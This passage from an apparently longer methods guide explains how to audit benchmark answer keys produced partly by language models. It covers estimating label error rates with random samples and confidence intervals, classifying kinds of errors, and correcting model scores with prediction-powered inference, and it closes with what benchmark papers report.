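Most of the saving on MALLS came from the model's rewriting. A person who corrects five of 100 entries can raise accuracy from 58% to 63% at most, so the model's replacements must account for the rest. As with self-review, rewriting works well when many labels are wrong but can damage a key that is already good. On a third dataset, where all 213 formulas were correct, the method introduced errors into up to 5% of them. If a key is already 97% right, it's safer to use the model's verdicts only to decide what people review first.

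### Why disputed labels don't give an error rate

MMLongBench-Doc has 1,082 questions about 135 PDFs, which average 47.5 pages. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrected 106 of the original entries. Zhang found them efficiently by looking at questions that one document-reading system answered confidently but got no points for.

Zhang states that the benchmark's overall error rate "remains unmeasured" and that finding it would take a uniform random audit. The count of 106 out of 1,082, or 9.8%, misses any wrong label where the system made the same mistake, because the system got its point and nobody looked at the question. It also excludes about 95 disputes that remain open because Zhang couldn't prove the label wrong.

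Checking both the disputed labels and a random sample of the undisputed ones can give an estimate of the error rate for the whole key. Suppose a system disputes 200 of 1,000 labels, and people find that 50 of those are wrong. They then check a random 100 of the 800 undisputed labels and find two wrong, which suggests about 16 in all 800. The estimated error rate is 66 in 1,000, or 6.6%. Using only the disputed labels would have given either 25% (50 of 200) or 5% (50 of 1,000).

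*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) shows why the unflagged labels matter. It uses the pattern of many models' answers to flag suspicious labels. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. At these rates, if it flagged 20 of 1,000 labels, about 16 of those 20 would be mislabelled or subjective, but so would about 29 of the other 980.

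### Sorting the errors by kind

A single error rate can combine problems that need different fixes. In 58 of Zhang's 106 corrections, the recorded answer was wrong, incomplete, or wrong about whether the document contained an answer. Rewriting the recorded answer would not have helped with the other 48, which involved ambiguous or badly worded questions and a PDF filed under the wrong name.

For labels that an annotator model has produced, Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026), in *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, offer a good example of sorting. They had Qwen2.5-32B read 1,975 sentences from radiology reports and decide whether each one compared the patient's X-ray with an earlier one. Its labels differed from the reference labels in 103 sentences, or 5.2%. The researchers examined each of these by hand:

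| Kind of disagreement | Sentences |
|---|---|
| The reference labels treat similar wording inconsistently | 58 |
| The model is clearly wrong | 30 |
| The human label is clearly wrong | 15 |

The model was therefore clearly wrong in only 1.5% of the sentences. But in 28 of those 30 errors, it missed words that only imply an earlier examination, such as "old". This error is systematic, but an instruction about such words might remove much of it.

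The 15 wrong human labels suggest that a human-checked sample will contain mistakes too. Wang and colleagues also looked only at disagreements, so any sentence that the model and the physicians both got wrong is missing from the table.

When a model disagrees with the reference labels, it can be hard to tell whether the model is wrong or the question has no clear answer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, suggest giving the model's instructions to two people who did not help make the reference labels. If they often disagree with the reference too, the task itself is probably ambiguous. The method is meant for subjective ratings, but it would also help with questions such as "What was the main reason for the loss?"

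### How many labels to check

To estimate an error rate, an author draws labels at random and has people check them against the documents. The true rate can be above zero even if the sample contains no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n labels is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 labels, that chance is about 5% when p is 3%, so finding no errors in 100 labels gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3% on the true rate. For n labels, the limit is about 3/n.

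When the sample does contain errors, the Wilson interval gives a reasonable range even for rates close to zero. If e is the share of checked labels that are wrong and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

(e + z²/2n ± z√(e(1 − e)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Labels checked | Upper limit if none are wrong | 95% interval if 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% to 5.6% |
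| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.1% to 4.3% |

Chen and colleagues found 97.3% of a sample of 300 LongBench Pro labels correct. The 95% confidence interval is about 95% to 99%, so about 20 to 80 of all 1,500 labels could be wrong.

The 300 labels consist of one for each combination of 25 tasks, two languages and six document lengths. This makes the overall error rate representative, but leaves only 12 labels per task. Even if all 12 are correct, the true error rate for that task could be as high as 22%. Each document length has 50 labels, and if all 50 are correct, the true error rate for that length could still be as high as about 6%.

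If an author expects some question types to have more errors, it makes sense to check a larger share of those and weight each type's error rate by its share of the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 1,200 look-up questions and 300 list questions, and people check 100 of each. They find one wrong look-up label and 12 wrong lists. The estimated overall error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 12%, or 3.2%. Dividing 13 errors by 200 checked labels would give 6.5%, which is too high because lists make up half the sample but only a fifth of the benchmark.

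Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, also recommend that the checked sample cover every subgroup the analysis will compare, and that it not be used to design prompts. A prompt improved by looking at the sample's labels may work better on that sample than on the rest of the data.

Checking all the questions about a few long documents saves reading time, but the labels provide less information than the same number from separate documents. This is because labels from one document often share a cause of error, such as a misread table heading. The formula for the effective number of judges also applies here. With ten labels from each of 20 documents and a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same document, the 200 labels provide about as much information as 105 independent ones.

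### Checking for what the label leaves out

Checking the entries on a list can't reveal the missing ones, so an audit needs to search for and count omissions separately.

An auditor can find errors most reliably by answering each question from the documents before seeing the label. When that takes too long, the auditor can check several models' answers for items missing from the label, as LongBench Pro's annotators did, and answer only a few questions from scratch to estimate how often all the models missed an item.

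Labels such as "none" and "not answerable" need their own rule. Among the MMLongBench-Doc questions beginning with "how many", 14 had the label 0 for something absent from the document and 56 had the label "Not answerable", even though some questions in the two groups were nearly identical. Zhang accepted "none" or 0 as an alternative only when the place named in the question exists and the thing is verifiably absent from it. For example, "none" is a correct count of the bicycles in a photograph that shows four vehicles and no bicycle, but it isn't a correct answer to a question about page 400 of a 50-page report.

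Zhang applied this rule to all 208 "Not answerable" labels and changed 14. One other label had looked like an empty set through two rounds of review, but a program that counted the candidates found that the set had one member.

### Correcting a model's score

The human-checked sample can also correct the scores of tested models. Suppose a model scores 62% on a full machine-written key of 1,500 labels. People check a random 200 of these. On those 200 questions, the model scores 60% by the machine-written key and 57% by the human one. The machine-written key overrated the model by three points on the sample, so the best estimate for the whole benchmark is 59%:

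corrected score = 62% − (60% − 57%) = 59%

This method, which statisticians call *prediction-powered inference*, combines many easily obtained, possibly biased measurements with a few trusted ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, work out the details for a judge model that marks answers right or wrong. The same arithmetic applies when the wrong marks come from the answer key. The estimate is unbiased even if the key's errors are systematic, as long as the human labels are right and the sample is random. Zhang's disputed questions could not be used for this estimate.

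The uncertainty has two sources:

variance ≈ p(1 − p)/N + (c − d²)/n

Here p is the model's score on the N machine-labelled questions, n is the number of human-checked questions, c is the share of checked questions on which the model's mark changes, and d is the net change.

Suppose 12 of the model's 200 answers lose their point under the human key and six gain one. Then c is 9% and d is 3%. The two terms are about 0.00016 and 0.00045, and the square root of their sum is about 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side, so the corrected score is 59%, give or take 4.8 points. With the 200 human labels alone, the score would be 57%, give or take 6.9 points. Matching the smaller margin would take about 400 human labels. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term, so adding more machine-labelled questions would hardly reduce it.

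This works well only if the two keys usually give the same marks. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the machine and human labels. In the example, the correlation is about 0.82, so a very large machine-labelled set could reduce the number of human labels needed by two-thirds. At a correlation of 0.3, the reduction would be only 9%.

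A tuned version of the method lets the author rely less on a poor key:

corrected score = 57% + λ × (62% − 60%)

Setting λ to 1 gives 59% again, while setting it to 0 leaves out the machine-written key and gives 57%. The best λ depends on how closely the two sets of marks agree.

The untuned method can produce large errors. In one experiment in *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), with 100 human labels, its mean squared error was 0.495, compared with 0.0014 for the human labels alone. The machine measurements were evaluator scores, presumably on a different scale from the human judgements. Calibrating them first removed the problem, but the result was barely more accurate than using only the human labels. Marks of 0 or 1 can't differ that much in scale, but an author should still compare the two margins of error before preferring the corrected score. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered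 Inference* (2026) also warns that the usual formula for the interval becomes unreliable when the human-checked sample is small, and suggests resampling methods instead.

The author has to calculate the correction separately for each tested model, because wrong labels affect models differently. Suppose the model above is A, the annotator model, and another model, B, scores 60% on the full key. On the 200 checked questions, B scores 58.5% by the machine-written key and 62% by the human one, because it often gave the right answer where the label was wrong. Adding this 3.5-point difference to B's full-key score gives 63.5%, which puts B 4.5 points ahead of A after correction instead of two points behind. Subtracting A's three-point correction from every model's score would not have changed the ranking.

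This takes no extra human checking, since people need to verify the 200 labels only once. But 200 labels are too few to rank A and B reliably. The margin of error on the gap between them is likely six points or more, so the 4.5-point lead could be due to chance.

### What authors should report

Error rates are most useful when authors break them down by question type and document length and include the counts. Readers can calculate a confidence interval from "2 wrong out of 60" but not from "96.7% correct" alone. Authors should count wrong entries, omissions and ambiguous questions separately, and say whether the auditors had the full documents.

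Authors should also report what each check did. That requires saving a copy of the labels after every step, and then comparing each copy with the human-checked sample. For 300 labels, an invented report might look like this:

| Labels after | Wrong | Of which omissions | Repaired in this step | Spoiled in this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 24 | 10 | – | – |
| Evidence recall | 15 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
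| Self-review | 14 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Human check | 6 | 5 | 8 | 0 |

In this example, self-review gained one label and could probably be dropped. Most of the remaining errors are omissions, so it would help to spend more human time looking for missing items.

A benchmark paper should name the exact model version used for each role: extracting facts, writing questions, reviewing labels, filtering by difficulty and judging answers. If any of those models is also evaluated on the benchmark, the paper should list the questions that model worked on, so that readers can check for self-bias.

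Authors should publish scores and rankings under both the original and corrected labels, because corrections can change the rankings substantially. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) compared rankings of text-to-SQL systems, which turn questions into database queries, on the same benchmark questions before and after correcting the errors. It found only a weak correlation between the two rankings. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the tasks in a recent update of BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, still contain errors, and that score gaps of up to about five points are too small to establish which system is better.

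*SALUS* audits a task automatically for about three cents, so benchmark authors can afford to repeat such a check with every update and have people review only the flagged tasks. When they correct a label, they should publish the old label, the new one and the page that supports the change, as Zhang did. They also need to give the corrected key a new version number, because scores on the two keys aren't comparable. Errors can otherwise carry over into later benchmarks. LoCoMo-Plus, a later memory benchmark, reused all 1,540 of LoCoMo's questions unchanged, including the 99 whose labels Penfield Labs had found to be wrong.
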